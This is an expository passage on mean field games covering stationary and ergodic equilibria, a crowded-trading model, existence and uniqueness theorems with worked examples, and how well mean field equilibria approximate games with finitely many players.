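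*An Adjoint-based Numerical Method for a class of nonlinear Fokker-Planck Equations* (2017) uses this adjoint relation for computation. It puts only the Hamilton–Jacobi operator on a grid and obtains the Fokker–Planck equation from its adjoint. The method preserves the total mass and keeps the density from going negative. *On a Mean Field Optimal Control Problem* (2019) studies equations with an extra term that averages over the whole population. This term breaks the adjoint relation and makes it harder to prove that solutions are regular.

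### Problems without a final time

Many applications, especially in economics, have no natural end date. The usual remedy is to discount the future at a rate ρ > 0 and look for a *stationary* equilibrium, in which individuals keep moving but their distribution stays the same. Laurière and Shi (2026), in *Picard-Based Acceleration of Newton Continuation for Mean Field Game PDE Systems*, set the resulting equations beside the finite-horizon ones. In the notation used here they are

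ρu − νΔu + H(x, Du) = F(x, m)

−νΔm − div( m D_pH(x, Du) ) = 0, with ∫ m dx = 1.

The time derivatives and the two end conditions are gone. The term ρu appears because a delay of length h multiplies all later costs by about 1 − ρh.

In the *ergodic* version, players care equally about all times and minimise their average cost per unit of time over an infinite horizon. The equations are the same, except that an unknown constant λ, the average cost, replaces ρu. They contain only derivatives of u, so they determine u only up to an added constant, which one can fix by requiring, say, ∫ u dx = 0.

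The static game from the first section has a dynamic counterpart that one can solve by hand. The players again pay x²/2 + log m(x), but now per unit of time, and they also pay |α|²/2 for effort while noise pushes them around. Try u = cx²/2 plus a constant. Each player then returns to the centre at speed c|x|, and the second equation gives a normal density with variance ν/c. The HJB equation becomes

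λ − νc + c²x²/2 = x²/2 − cx²/(2ν) − ½ log(2πν/c).

The coefficients of x² match when c² = 1 − c/ν. For ν = 1 this gives c = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, so the crowd's variance is about 1.618, compared with 1 in the static game. The variance is larger because noise scatters the players and fully undoing it isn't worth the effort. As ν goes to zero, the variance returns to 1. For ν = 1 the average cost λ is about −0.542, and a finite-horizon player would have to add the effect of their starting position to it.

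With discounting, the condition is c² = 1 − c(ρ + 1/ν). For ν = ρ = 1 the variance rises to 2.41, because impatient players put less effort into reaching positions that pay off later. For ρ = 0.01 the variance is 1.625, and ρu at the origin is −0.547, close to λ. This illustrates a general result recalled by Laurière and Shi that, under suitable assumptions, ρu tends to λ as ρ goes to zero.

In a long but finite game, the population stays near the ergodic distribution most of the time, apart from adjustments at the start and near the end. In between, u(t, x) is roughly λ(T − t) plus the ergodic value function. This is the *turnpike* property, named after the way drivers spend most of a long trip on the motorway.

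### The same loop in discrete time

If there are finitely many states and actions and time moves in steps, sums replace the differential equations. Let c(x, a, m) be the cost of action a in state x, and P(y | x, a) the probability of moving from x to y. The value function solves a backward recursion,

u_T(x) = G(x, m_T),

uₜ(x) = minₐ [ c(x, a, mₜ) + Σ_y P(y | x, a) uₜ₊₁(y) ],

and the population follows a forward one,

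mₜ₊₁(y) = Σₓ Σₐ mₜ(x) πₜ(a | x) P(y | x, a).

Here πₜ(a | x) is the share of players in state x who choose action a. Guo and Laurière give these recursions with rewards in place of costs, and allow the transition probabilities to depend on the crowd too. The adjoint relation is now a matrix transpose. For a fixed strategy, the backward recursion multiplies a vector of values by the matrix of transition probabilities, and the forward recursion multiplies the vector of population shares by the transposed matrix.

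Discrete models often need randomised strategies. Suppose everyone stands in a hall with two equally distant exits, and each person's final cost is the share of the crowd at the exit they choose. If everyone expects the crowd to go left, everyone goes right, and the expectation is wrong. Expectations are correct only if half go each way, and both exits then cost the same, ½. In continuous time with the effort cost |α|²/2, this kind of tie cannot occur where u has a gradient, because −Du is the only minimiser.

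Guo and Laurière also point out that an equilibrium strategy can prescribe any action at a state no player ever reaches, because that choice doesn't affect anyone's expected cost. A strategy computed from the backward recursion meets a stronger condition, since it is optimal from every state. This difference matters when comparing computed strategies.

### Following one random player

Instead of functions on the whole space, one can describe the equilibrium by the random path of one representative agent. Write Yₜ = u(t, Xₜ) for the agent's remaining cost and Zₜ = Du(t, Xₜ) for the slope at their position. Itô's formula and the HJB equation then give two *forward-backward stochastic differential equations*:

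dXₜ = −Zₜ dt + √(2ν) dBₜ, where X₀ has distribution m₀,

dYₜ = −( |Zₜ|²/2 + F(Xₜ, 𝓛(Xₜ)) ) dt + √(2ν) Zₜ·dBₜ, where Y_T = G(X_T, 𝓛(X_T)).

The position X has an initial condition, and the remaining cost Y has a terminal condition. The crowd appears as 𝓛(Xₜ), as in the McKean–Vlasov equation. Z is part of the unknown solution. The final value of Y depends on all the noise up to time T, but the noise after time t is still unknown at t. The term with Z adjusts Y as each shock arrives.

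Differentiating the HJB equation gives a similar equation for the slope of the value function. Along the agent's path, this slope, Zₜ, drifts at the rate −DₓF and ends at DₓG. Without noise, the stochastic equations reduce to ordinary ones, and the player's acceleration equals DₓF, the gradient of the crowd cost. Players therefore speed up as they move toward a crowded place. If the crowd is not changing, this is because someone who has to cross a packed spot does best to cross it quickly and save their effort for elsewhere. *Global Well-Posedness of First-Order Mean Field Games and Master Equations* (2023) uses a forward-backward pair of ordinary differential equations of this kind to express the gradient of the value function in noise-free games.

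### Selling while everyone else is selling

Most mean field games can only be solved approximately. A model of crowded trading is an exception, and it shows in a few lines how the two equations interact. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle (2016), in *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding*, consider a large number of fund managers who each have to buy or sell a block of the same share by time T.

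A trader holds Qₜ shares, with a negative number for someone who still has to buy, and chooses the speed αₜ at which this inventory changes, dQₜ = αₜ dt. Selling means α < 0. The price follows

dSₜ = γμₜ dt + σ dWₜ,

where μₜ is the average trading speed of all traders and W is a Brownian motion. When the crowd sells, the price drifts down, and γ measures how strongly. The trader's own speed affects only their own terms: a trade at speed α takes place at S + κα per share, so fast sellers get less. At time T the trader values the leftover stock at Q_T(S_T − A·Q_T), which penalises large leftovers. Holding stock also costs φQ² per unit of time, because the price may move against the holder.

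This setting differs from the standard one in three ways. The traders interact through their speeds rather than their positions. Inventory has no noise of its own, so ν = 0. Price shocks affect all traders at once, which would normally make the crowd's path random.

The price shocks drop out here for a simple reason. By the product rule, cash plus the market value of the stock at time T equals Q₀S₀ + ∫ Q dS − κ∫ α² dt. The trader cannot foresee dW, so its contribution averages to zero. Maximising expected wealth minus the penalties is therefore the same as minimising

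∫₀ᵀ ( κα² + φQ² − γμₜQ ) dt + A·Q_T²,

which contains neither the price nor any chance. The term −γμₜQ is the cost that the crowd imposes. If the others are selling, μₜ is negative and every share the trader still holds loses value at the rate γ|μₜ|.

Against a known flow μₜ, the value function u(t, q) solves

−∂ₜu + (∂_q u)²/(4κ) = φq² − γμₜq, with u(T, q) = Aq²,

and the best speed is −∂_q u/(2κ). Meanwhile, the distribution m of inventories obeys ∂ₜm − ∂_q( m ∂_q u/(2κ) ) = 0. Since all the costs are quadratic, try u = ½b(t)q² − r(t)q + k(t). The terms in q² and in q must match separately, which gives

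b′ = b²/(2κ) − 2φ, with b(T) = 2A,

r′ = br/(2κ) − γμₜ, with r(T) = 0.

The best speed is then (r − bq)/(2κ). Averaging it over all the traders shows that the average inventory E satisfies E′ = (r − bE)/(2κ), and consistency requires μₜ = E′. So r = 2κE′ + bE. Differentiate this, insert the equations for r′ and b′, and everything that contains b cancels:

2κE″ + γE′ − 2φE = 0, with E(0) = E₀ and κE′(T) + A·E(T) = 0.

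The two coupled partial differential equations reduce to one ordinary differential equation for the average inventory. Like the original system, it has one condition at time 0, which comes from the population's starting point, and one at time T, which comes from the value function.

With κ = φ = T = E₀ = 1, A = 2 and γ = 3, e^(st) is a solution when 2s² + 3s − 2 = 0, so s is ½ or −2. The function e^(−2t) satisfies the end condition by itself, because −2 + 2 = 0, so E(t) = e^(−2t). A direct check confirms that this is an equilibrium. A trader who expects the flow μₜ = −2e^(−2t) minimises the integral of α² + Q² + 6e^(−2t)Q, plus 2Q_T² at the end. By the calculus of variations, the optimal Q must satisfy Q″ = Q + 3e^(−2t), and Q = e^(−2t) does.

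If the price does not respond to trading (γ = 0), the equation becomes E″ = E, and the traders sell more slowly.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling speed at time 0 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Stock left at t = ½ | 0.557 | 0.368 |
| Stock left at t = 1 | 0.257 | 0.135 |

Each trader sells sooner because they expect the others' sales to lower the price of any stock kept for later. Selling early is worthwhile even though fast trades are expensive. Since all the traders reason this way, their sales cause the price fall they are trying to avoid. The total drop is 3 × (1 − 0.135) ≈ 2.59.

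Rushing to sell leaves the traders worse off as a group. If they all start with one share, the price fall costs each of them γ(1 − E(T)²)/2, which depends on how much they sell in total but not on how early they sell it. In equilibrium, each trader's total cost, including all the penalties, is 2.74. If they all sold at the slower pace of the γ = 0 column while γ was still 3, it would be 2.50. A planner would have them sell even more slowly, leaving 0.47 of each share unsold and reducing the cost to 2.41. But if everyone else sold that slowly, a single trader would gain by selling earlier.

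The formula for the best speed also covers traders whose inventory differs from the average. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle rewrite it as

α(t, q) = E′(t) + b(t)(E(t) − q)/(2κ).

With γ = 3 the speed at time 0 is about −0.91 − 1.09q. A trader who has nothing to sell (q = 0) should therefore start by selling shares they do not own. Their short position peaks at about 0.19 shares just after halfway, and they then buy back some of the shares at the lower price, finishing 0.12 short. This earns them about 0.17 after the penalties. A trader who has to buy one share starts at a speed of 0.19, instead of the 1.09 they would choose if γ were 0, because the share will soon be cheaper.

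When κ, φ, A and E₀ are positive, the equation rules out an average inventory that falls and then starts to rise before the end, although Cardaliaguet and Lehalle report numerical settings in which this happens. To turn from falling to rising and still meet the end condition, the average would need a positive peak or a negative trough. Neither is possible, because the equation gives E″ the same sign as E wherever E′ = 0. With Cardaliaguet and Lehalle's parameters (γ = 0.01, κ = 1.5, φ = 0.03, A = 2.5, T = 5, E₀ = 10), the solution falls steadily from 10 to 0.96.

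Real traders do not solve for an equilibrium, so the paper also includes a theorem on whether they could learn it through repeated trading. Each morning, every trader has an estimate of the day's total flow and trades optimally against it. In the evening, they see a noisy measurement of the actual flow and move their estimate toward it by a fraction of the gap that shrinks roughly like 1/n on day n. They need not know that they are playing a game. If γ is small enough, their estimates end up within a fixed multiple of the measurement error of the equilibrium flow, even if the traders differ in how much they dislike risk. The theorem does not specify how small γ must be, so it leaves open whether a market with γ = 3 would settle in this way.

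## When does an equilibrium exist, and when is there only one?

A mean field equilibrium is a fixed point of the map from the path of distributions that players expect to the path that results. In the meeting example, this map is S ↦ S/2 + 5, which sends expected starting times between 0 and 20 to actual ones between 5 and 15. The graph of a continuous function that maps an interval into itself must cross the diagonal, so we know without solving the equation that at least one expected time is correct.

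Schauder's theorem extends the argument from intervals to sets of functions or distributions. By this theorem, a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member.

### From a guessed path to the path it induces

The map Ψ sends a guessed path μ to a new path m = Ψ(μ). To find m, we solve the HJB equation backward for u, with the costs F(x, μₜ) and G(x, μ_T). We then solve the Fokker–Planck equation forward from m₀ with the drift −Du. If m = μ, then u and m solve the MFG system.

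Cardaliaguet proves that Ψ has a fixed point when the effort cost is |α|²/2. He assumes that F and G are bounded by C₀ in absolute value and are Lipschitz with constant C₀ in position and in the distribution, measured by d₁. He also assumes that G has two derivatives in x, bounded uniformly over distributions, and that m₀ has a smooth density and a finite second moment.

These assumptions limit how fast players move. A player who starts a distance h from another can copy the other's control. If both receive the same noise, they stay a distance h apart, so the copying player's cost is at most (1 + T)C₀h higher. The slope of u is therefore at most K = (1 + T)C₀. Players move at a speed equal to this slope, so their speed is also at most K.

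The crowd then cannot change abruptly. Between times s and t a player moves on average at most

K|t − s| + √(2νd|t − s|),

which also bounds d₁(mₛ, mₜ). Nor can the crowd spread out without limit, because the bound on speed keeps the second moment below a constant.

The paths that satisfy both bounds form a convex set, since a mixture of two such paths satisfies them too. The set is compact because the bounds prevent mass from escaping to infinity and paths from oscillating arbitrarily fast. Ψ maps this set into itself.

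We still have to check that Ψ is continuous. If two guesses differ by at most ε in d₁ at every time, the costs differ by at most C₀ε and the value functions by at most (1 + T)C₀ε. The slopes of the value functions are also close because the noise smooths u; this would not follow from the closeness of the value functions alone. The drifts are therefore close, and so are the resulting crowds. Schauder's theorem then guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it does not provide a way to find it or show that it is unique.

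Without a bound on speeds, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose that players on a line have no running cost except effort, α²/2, and that the terminal cost is G = −xM, where M is the average final position. Each player wants to end up on the same side of zero as the crowd, and this incentive grows with the crowd's distance from zero. If players expect a final average of M, the value function is −Mx − M²(T − t)/2, so everyone moves at velocity M and the average goes from M₀ to M₀ + TM. If T = 1 and M₀ = ½, the actual final average is M + ½ for every expected M, so no expectation is correct. The proof fails here because the slope of G has size |M|, which can be arbitrarily large.

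### Making the HJB equation linear

The proof takes for granted that the HJB equation has exactly one smooth solution for each guess. The difficulty is the term |Du|²/2, but for quadratic effort a change of variable removes it. Set

w = exp(−u/(2ν)), so that u = −2ν log w.

For ν = 1 this is w = exp(−u/2). Then

|Du|²/2 = 2ν²|Dw|²/w² and −νΔu = 2ν²Δw/w − 2ν²|Dw|²/w².

The squares cancel when the two expressions are added, and what remains of the HJB equation is

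−∂ₜw − νΔw = −Fw/(2ν), with w(T, x) = exp(−G(x, μ_T)/(2ν)).

This is a heat equation run backward from T with an extra term proportional to w. Standard theory gives one smooth positive solution, whose logarithm gives u. The substitution is called the Hopf–Cole transform. Cardaliaguet's notes give it with the wrong sign, as w = exp(u/2). With that sign, the squared gradient terms add instead of cancelling, so the equation stays nonlinear.

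For other effort costs, which have no such shortcut, Cardaliaguet and Porretta bound the slope of u directly, then apply Schauder's theorem as before. Their result also covers *non-separable* Hamiltonians, in which the crowd affects the cost or the result of moving, so H cannot be split into an effort part and a crowd part F.

### When several responses tie

If several strategies tie for best against a guess, Ψ produces a set of results instead of one. Kakutani's theorem covers this case. It requires each set of results to be convex and the graph of Ψ to be closed, meaning that limits of points on the graph also lie on it.

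This version is needed for the hall with two equally distant exits, where everyone avoids the exit they expect to be crowded. As the share of players expected on the left rises past ½, the actual share there jumps from 1 to 0, so its graph never meets the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. But when players expect exactly half, every split is a best response. This adds a vertical segment to the graph at ½, and the segment crosses the diagonal.

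For existence in games with finitely many states and actions, Guo and Laurière assume only that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the population. They also give a version based on Banach's theorem, which yields both existence and uniqueness when any two guesses lead to results that are closer together than the guesses were. This condition is extremely strict. With two states, two actions, T = 10 and transitions that don't depend on the crowd, it requires the best strategy to change by less than a millionth as much as the crowd does. Best responses in such games usually jump, as they do in the example with two exits.

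### Costs and motions outside the theorem

Cardaliaguet's assumptions exclude local costs such as F = m(x), because two crowds can be close in d₁ while their densities differ. On the interval from 0 to 1, the density 1 + sin(2πkx) is at distance 1/(2πk) from the uniform density. For k = 100 this distance is about 0.0016, yet the densities differ by as much as 1. Proofs for local costs need other estimates, which Cardaliaguet and Porretta develop separately.

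Without noise, the smoothing step is missing. Existence proofs then generally need a separable Hamiltonian and a restriction on the initial distribution, such as compact support, even when the costs depend smoothly on the crowd (Mészáros and Osborne, 2026, *Numerical analysis of first-order mean field games under displacement monotonicity*).

A third restriction is on growth. One of the most general earlier theorems allowed the drift and the noise to grow at most linearly with distance. This rules out a drift of −x³, even though such a drift only pulls distant players back toward the centre. Shaposhnikov and Shatilovich (2025), in *Analysis of mean field games via Fokker-Planck-Kolmogorov equations*, remove this limit using a *Lyapunov function*, a function V(x) that goes to infinity with distance and whose average over the crowd stays bounded under the dynamics. This bound replaces the one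 on the second moment in preventing mass from escaping to infinity. Their theorem also lets the drift, the noise and the costs depend on the entire path of distributions, not only the current one. The control must still enter the motion linearly, and the running cost must be convex in it.

### Aversion to crowds

Existence requires little more than continuity and some control over where players can go. Uniqueness depends on how players feel about one another. The standard sufficient condition comes from Lasry and Lions:

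∫ (F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)) d(m₁ − m₂)(x) ≥ 0 for all distributions m₁ and m₂,

and the same for G. The difference m₁ − m₂ is positive where the first crowd has more people and negative where it has fewer. The condition therefore requires that replacing m₂ by m₁ raises costs where people are added, relative to where they are removed.

Suppose there are two rooms and the cost of each is the share of people in it. If the shares change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), the shares and the costs both change by 0.3 and −0.3, and the products of these changes sum to 0.18. If people like company and the cost is minus the share, the sum is −0.18 and the condition fails.

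For F = m(x) the integral is ∫ (m₁ − m₂)² dx, and any other increasing function of the density, such as log m(x), also gives a non-negative result. A cost that is the same at every position, like the smog in the earlier example, gives exactly zero. Multiplying out the integral shows that, when it is non-negative, the total crowd cost of two populations would not rise if each faced the other's crowd instead of its own.

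### The uniqueness proof

Suppose that (u₁, m₁) and (u₂, m₂) both solve the MFG system with effort cost |α|²/2, and write ū = u₁ − u₂ and m̄ = m₁ − m₂. Subtracting the HJB equations and the Fokker–Planck equations gives

−∂ₜū − νΔū + ½(|Du₁|² − |Du₂|²) = F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂),

∂ₜm̄ − νΔm̄ − div(m₁Du₁ − m₂Du₂) = 0.

Multiply the upper equation by m̄ and the lower one by ū, integrate both over x, and subtract the former from the latter. The time derivatives combine into the derivative of ∫ ūm̄ dx. The noise terms cancel, because two integrations by parts turn ∫ ūΔm̄ dx into ∫ m̄Δū dx. One integration by parts in the divergence term leaves

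d/dt ∫ ūm̄ dx = −∫ (F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)) m̄ dx + ∫ [ ½(|Du₁|² − |Du₂|²)(m₁ − m₂) − Dū·(m₁Du₁ − m₂Du₂) ] dx.

Now collect the terms in square brackets that contain m₁:

½|Du₁|² − ½|Du₂|² − |Du₁|² + Du₁·Du₂ = −½|Du₁ − Du₂|².

The terms with m₂ give the same expression. Therefore

d/dt ∫ ūm̄ dx = −∫ (F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)) m̄ dx − ½ ∫ (m₁ + m₂)|Dū|² dx.

Under the monotonicity condition on F, neither term on the right is positive, so ∫ ūm̄ dx never increases. It is zero at time 0, since both crowds start from m₀. At time T it equals ∫ (G(x, m₁) − G(x, m₂)) m̄ dx, which is non-negative by the condition on G. The integral must therefore be zero throughout.

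The last integral is then also zero, so Du₁ = Du₂ wherever there are players. Both crowds have the same drift and the same starting distribution, so m₁ = m₂. The costs are then equal, so u₁ = u₂.

By the verification formula in the previous section, a player who faces crowd 1 but uses the strategy from equilibrium 2 loses ½|Dū|² per unit of time. The integral of the |Dū|² term adds up what both populations would lose by adopting each other's strategies. Each strategy is best against its own crowd, so this loss can't be negative.

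Cardaliaguet and Porretta show that for other separable Hamiltonians, convexity of H in the slope replaces the completed square. If H is convex but not strictly convex, the crowd costs must satisfy a stricter form of the condition. In discrete time, Guo and Laurière prove that the population's path is unique if monotonicity is strict and the transitions don't depend on the crowd. The strategy may still not be unique, as in the example of the two exits.

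### Three equilibria in a game with two states

Uniqueness can fail when players want to be where the others are. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, study a case simple enough to solve by hand. Each player is in state 1 or state −1 and chooses a rate a of switching, at a cost of a²/2 per unit of time. Let m be the share of players in state 1 minus the share in state −1, starting at m₀ and ending at M at time T. A player in state x at time T has a final cost of −Mx, which rewards players in the majority and penalizes the rest. For two values M and M′, the integral in the monotonicity condition is −(M − M′)², which is negative whenever M and M′ differ, so the condition fails.

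Suppose that players expect M > 0. Let z(t) be the advantage of being in state 1, which is u(t, −1) − u(t, 1). Players in state 1 stay there. A player in state −1 chooses the rate that minimises a²/2 − az, so a = z, and gains z²/2 per unit of time from being able to switch. Hence

z′ = z²/2 with z(T) = 2M, which gives z(t) = 2M/(1 + M(T − t)).

The share of players in state −1 shrinks at the rate z, so by time T it has been divided by (1 + MT)². It starts at (1 − m₀)/2 and must end at (1 − M)/2. Expectations are therefore correct when

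(1 − M)(1 + MT)² = 1 − m₀.

If players expect a majority in state −1, the same equation holds with the signs of M and m₀ reversed.

If the start is balanced (m₀ = 0), then M = 0 is always a solution, because nobody has a reason to switch if nobody expects a majority. If players expect a small lead M, the actual lead is about 2TM. For T below ½, the actual lead is smaller than the expected one, so M = 0 is the only solution. For T above ½, a small expected lead produces a larger actual one, until few players are left who can still switch. For T = 2, the solutions are M = 0 and M = ±√3/2 ≈ ±0.866.

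An initial majority doesn't settle the outcome either. If 75% of the players start in state 1 (m₀ = ½) and T = 2, there are again three equilibria:

| Final M | Share ending in state 1 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.940 | 97% | −0.78 |
| −0.174 | 41% | 0.02 |
| −0.766 | 12% | −0.31 |

In the last row, a three-quarters majority dissolves only because everyone expects it to. The players would be better off in the first row, but no single player can bring that about. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the horizon at which three equilibria appear rises from ½ for a balanced start to 2 when everybody starts in the same state. Beyond T = 2 there are always three. (With finitely many players the game has only one equilibrium, and as their number grows, it approaches the one in which the initial majority keeps its lead.)

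### Long and short horizons

The terminal cost −xM that left one game without an equilibrium can also produce several. Bardi and Fischer (2017), in *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games*, add a speed limit of 1 and set the cost of effort to c₀α². The best speed is then M/(2c₀), or 1 in the direction of M if that is slower, and expectations are correct when

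M = M₀ + T · (best speed).

If T < 2c₀, there is exactly one equilibrium. If T > 2c₀ and the initial average M₀ is within T − 2c₀ of zero, there are three. For example, with c₀ = ½, T = 2 and M₀ = ½, the average can end at 2.5, −0.5 or −1.5. If T = 2c₀ and M₀ = 0, there are infinitely many. The strength of the noise does not affect these results, because the noise averages out of M.

The terminal cost violates the monotonicity condition at every horizon, yet the equilibrium is unique when T is small, so the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Bardi and Fischer also prove a general uniqueness theorem for short horizons that requires neither monotonicity nor a convex Hamiltonian. Lions had presented a version of it in a 2009 lecture.

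The idea is to follow the difference between two supposed equilibria around the loop. A difference between the crowds causes at most a proportional difference in the slopes of u. Since both crowds start from m₀, a difference in slopes can separate them only gradually, by an amount that shrinks with T. If Φ is the largest squared difference in slopes, one trip around the loop gives

Φ ≤ (aT + bT²)Φ

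for some constants a and b. When T is small enough for the bracket to be below 1, Φ has to be zero. The same argument gives uniqueness at any horizon if the costs depend weakly enough on the crowd.

This argument requires the Hamiltonian's derivative to change gradually. If players can move at any speed up to the limit without penalty, then H = |p|, which has a kink at zero, and the slightest expected advantage makes everyone move at full speed. In that game, with M₀ = 0, everyone going right, everyone going left and everyone staying put are all equilibria for every T > 0. This agrees with the threshold 2c₀, which goes to zero as c₀ does.

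### Monotonicity along displacements

Monotonicity in the sense of Lasry and Lions compares the costs of two crowds at the same position. *Displacement monotonicity* instead pairs the players of one crowd with those of the other and compares the slopes of the cost. If X₁ and X₂ are the positions of a random pair, with distributions m₁ and m₂, the condition on F is

E[ (DₓF(X₁, m₁) − DₓF(X₂, m₂)) · (X₁ − X₂) ] ≥ 0

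for every way of pairing the crowds, and similarly for G. On a line, the player of a pair who is farther to the right must, on average, have a stronger incentive to move left.

The proof of uniqueness resembles the earlier one. Give the players in two equilibria the same starting points and noise, and let Z be the difference between the positions of a pair and A the difference between their controls. On average, a player's control changes at the rate DₓF, so

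d/dt E[Z·A] = E|A|² + E[ Z · (DₓF(X₁, m₁) − DₓF(X₂, m₂)) ] ≥ 0.

E[Z·A] is zero at the start, because Z = 0 there. At time T each control equals −DₓG, so the condition on G makes E[Z·A] at most zero. The expectation must therefore be zero throughout, so A = 0 and hence Z = 0.

Neither condition implies the other. For example, F(x) = (x² − 1)² doesn't depend on the crowd, so the Lasry–Lions integral is zero and that condition holds. But displacement monotonicity requires F to be convex in x, and this function has minima at −1 and 1 with a local maximum at 0. The difference matters when there is no noise. If everyone starts at 0 and the horizon is long, players are indifferent between moving to −1 and moving to 1, so any split of the crowd between them is an equilibrium. With noise, u is smooth and the equilibrium is unique.

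If F = x²/2 − x·mean(m), players want to be close to the average position. The Lasry–Lions integral is −(mean(m₁) − mean(m₂))², which is negative whenever the averages differ. But DₓF = x − mean(m), so the displacement condition is E|Z|² − |E[Z]|² ≥ 0, where Z = X₁ − X₂. This always holds because the left-hand side is the variance of Z. If there is no terminal cost, the pulls toward the average cancel out across the population in equilibrium, so the average stays where it started.

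Gangbo, Mészáros, Mou and Zhang develop displacement monotonicity for non-separable Hamiltonians in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* (2021). For costs that depend on the crowd nonlocally, the Lasry–Lions theory covers only the separable case. According to Mészáros and Osborne, displacement monotonicity yields existence, uniqueness and stability, with or without noise and for very general initial distributions. However, displacement monotonicity has no version for costs that depend on the density at a player's own position.

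A stronger attraction to the crowd can break the condition. With F = x²/2 − c·x·mean(m), the condition holds only for c ≤ 1. For c = 2, the average position E(t) satisfies E″ = −E with E′(T) = 0, so E(t) = A·cos(T − t) for some constant A. When T = π/2, every value of A gives an equilibrium if the crowd's initial average position is zero, and no equilibrium exists otherwise.

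## How close is the limit to a game with finitely many players?

The mean field equilibrium could fail to describe a game with finitely many players in two ways. If all N players use the mean field strategy, one of them might gain a lot by switching to another. Or the exact Nash equilibria of the N-player game might not approach the mean field equilibrium as N grows. A short calculation rules out both for the fishing game.

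With c = 1, the mean field equilibrium is a = ½. Suppose N − 1 boats fish for ½ and the remaining boat takes into account that it makes up 1/N of the average. Its cost is a²(½ + 1/N) − a(N + 1)/(2N), which is lowest at a = (N + 1)/(2(N + 2)). By switching to this from ½, the boat gains 1/(8N(N + 2)). With ten boats that is 0.001, compared with a profit of 0.125. In the exact N-boat equilibrium, every boat fishes for N/(2N + 1), which is 0.476 for ten boats and 0.498 for a hundred. Time and noise make it harder to determine how much one boat can gain by deviating and, especially, how close exact equilibria are to the limit.

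### What one player can gain by deviating

An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Let N players use the mean field strategy −Du(t, x), and suppose that the drift does not depend on the crowd and that F and G change by at most K per unit of d₁. Write Jᴺ(β) for player 1's cost when they use β and the others don't deviate, and J(β) for the cost of β against the theoretical path (mₜ). Let r be the largest value over time of the expected distance between mₜ and the empirical measure of the other players. Replacing one crowd by the other changes any strategy's cost by at most K(1 + T)r, so for every β

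Jᴺ(β) ≥ J(β) − K(1 + T)r ≥ J(−Du) − K(1 + T)r ≥ Jᴺ(−Du) − 2K(1 + T)r.

The middle inequality holds because −Du is optimal against (mₜ). The mean field strategy is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2K(1 + T)r, which goes to zero by the law of large numbers.

Players need to know only the time and their own state to use this strategy, because they can compute u in advance. The deviator may also watch everyone's position and noise, but this does not help, since the verification argument covers any control that does not anticipate future noise. Cardaliaguet, who proves a version of this theorem, calls it rather "cheap" because it gives no information about the exact equilibria.

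If the drift depends on the crowd, a player who deviates also shifts the other players slightly. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) shows that, when the drift is bounded, the empirical measure still converges to the mean field path, even conditional on where the deviating player starts.

### How fast the gain shrinks

The convergence rate depends on how the crowd enters the costs. If it enters only through an average, such as the mean position, the central limit theorem gives an error of order N^(−1/2) in every dimension. Huang, Malhamé and Caines treated this case in both their linear-quadratic and nonlinear models.

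If the costs depend on the whole distribution, the dimension d of a player's state matters. A thousand points spread evenly over an interval of length 1 are 0.001 apart, but in a cube of side 1 they are 0.1 apart. The spacing of N points is about N^(−1/d), and the distance d₁ from the points to a smooth density cannot be much smaller. For independent draws, Fournier and Guillin proved a bound on d₁ of order N^(−1/2) for d = 1 and N^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3, with an extra logarithmic factor for d = 2.

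*Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games* (Carmona and Delarue, 2012) obtains ε of order N^(−1/(d+4)). It assumes that the drift is linear in the state and the control, that the noise has constant strength, and that the costs are convex. The costs may grow quadratically, so the theorem covers many linear-quadratic games. The proof must also rule out deviations that use enormous efforts, which convexity does because such efforts cost more than they can gain. Carmona and Delarue note that the rate is not optimal. For d = 3, reducing ε tenfold at this rate requires multiplying N by ten million, compared with a thousand for N^(−1/3) and a hundred for N^(−1/2).

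Other settings have their own rates:

- With finitely many states, *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games* (2017) proves a bound of order N^(−1/2). Under weaker assumptions ε still goes to zero, but the proof gives no rate.
- In discrete time with risk-averse players, *Discrete-time mean field games with risk averse-agents* (2020) has an exponent just below ¼ for d ≤ 2 and equal to 1/(2d) for d ≥ 3.
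- For the followers in a game with a leader, the bound in *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (2025) has a term of order N^(−1/2) and a slower one, which determines the rate.

All of these are upper bounds, and the true gain can be much smaller. In the fishing game it is of order 1/N², because the deviator's best response differs from ½ by an amount of order 1/N, and near a minimum the cost changes with the square of the distance from it.

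Games in which traders interact through an average also have better bounds than the general ones. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), a model of trading around changes to a stock index, reports that Neuman and Voß proved a bound of order 1/N for traders who are selling off their holdings, for deviations of bounded size and under a restriction on the horizon. The paper's own guarantee applies when all traders start with no inventory and does not cover play after an arbitrary history. This limitation makes sense for any strategy computed in advance from one path (mₜ), because the strategy may no longer be a good response if the actual crowd has strayed far from that path.

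### Why exact equilibria are harder

The argument for ε-Nash equilibria starts from a known strategy. An exact equilibrium of the N-player game instead comes from N coupled equations in Nd variables, so the system changes as N grows. Proving that these equilibria converge requires bounds on the solutions that do not get worse with N, and for a long time no such bounds were known.

The players may also react to one another. Suppose every other player's strategy is to walk toward player 1. If player 1 moves by a distance C, the whole crowd eventually moves by about C, instead of the C/N in the earlier estimate. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out such strategies, so a proof has to show that they don't matter in the limit.

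How much players can react depends on which strategies the game allows. An *open-loop* strategy fixes the control in advance as a function of the starting positions and the noises. A *closed-loop* strategy makes the control a function of the players' current states. When one player deviates, open-loop players keep the same controls, while closed-loop players respond because the deviator's state has changed.

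When boats share a stock of fish for two seasons, a boat that takes more in the first leaves a smaller stock. Closed-loop competitors see this and fish less in the second season, which benefits that boat. Open-loop competitors do not cut back, so the boat gains less from overfishing. The two versions of the game therefore have different equilibria. In a large fleet the difference is small because one boat barely changes the stock.

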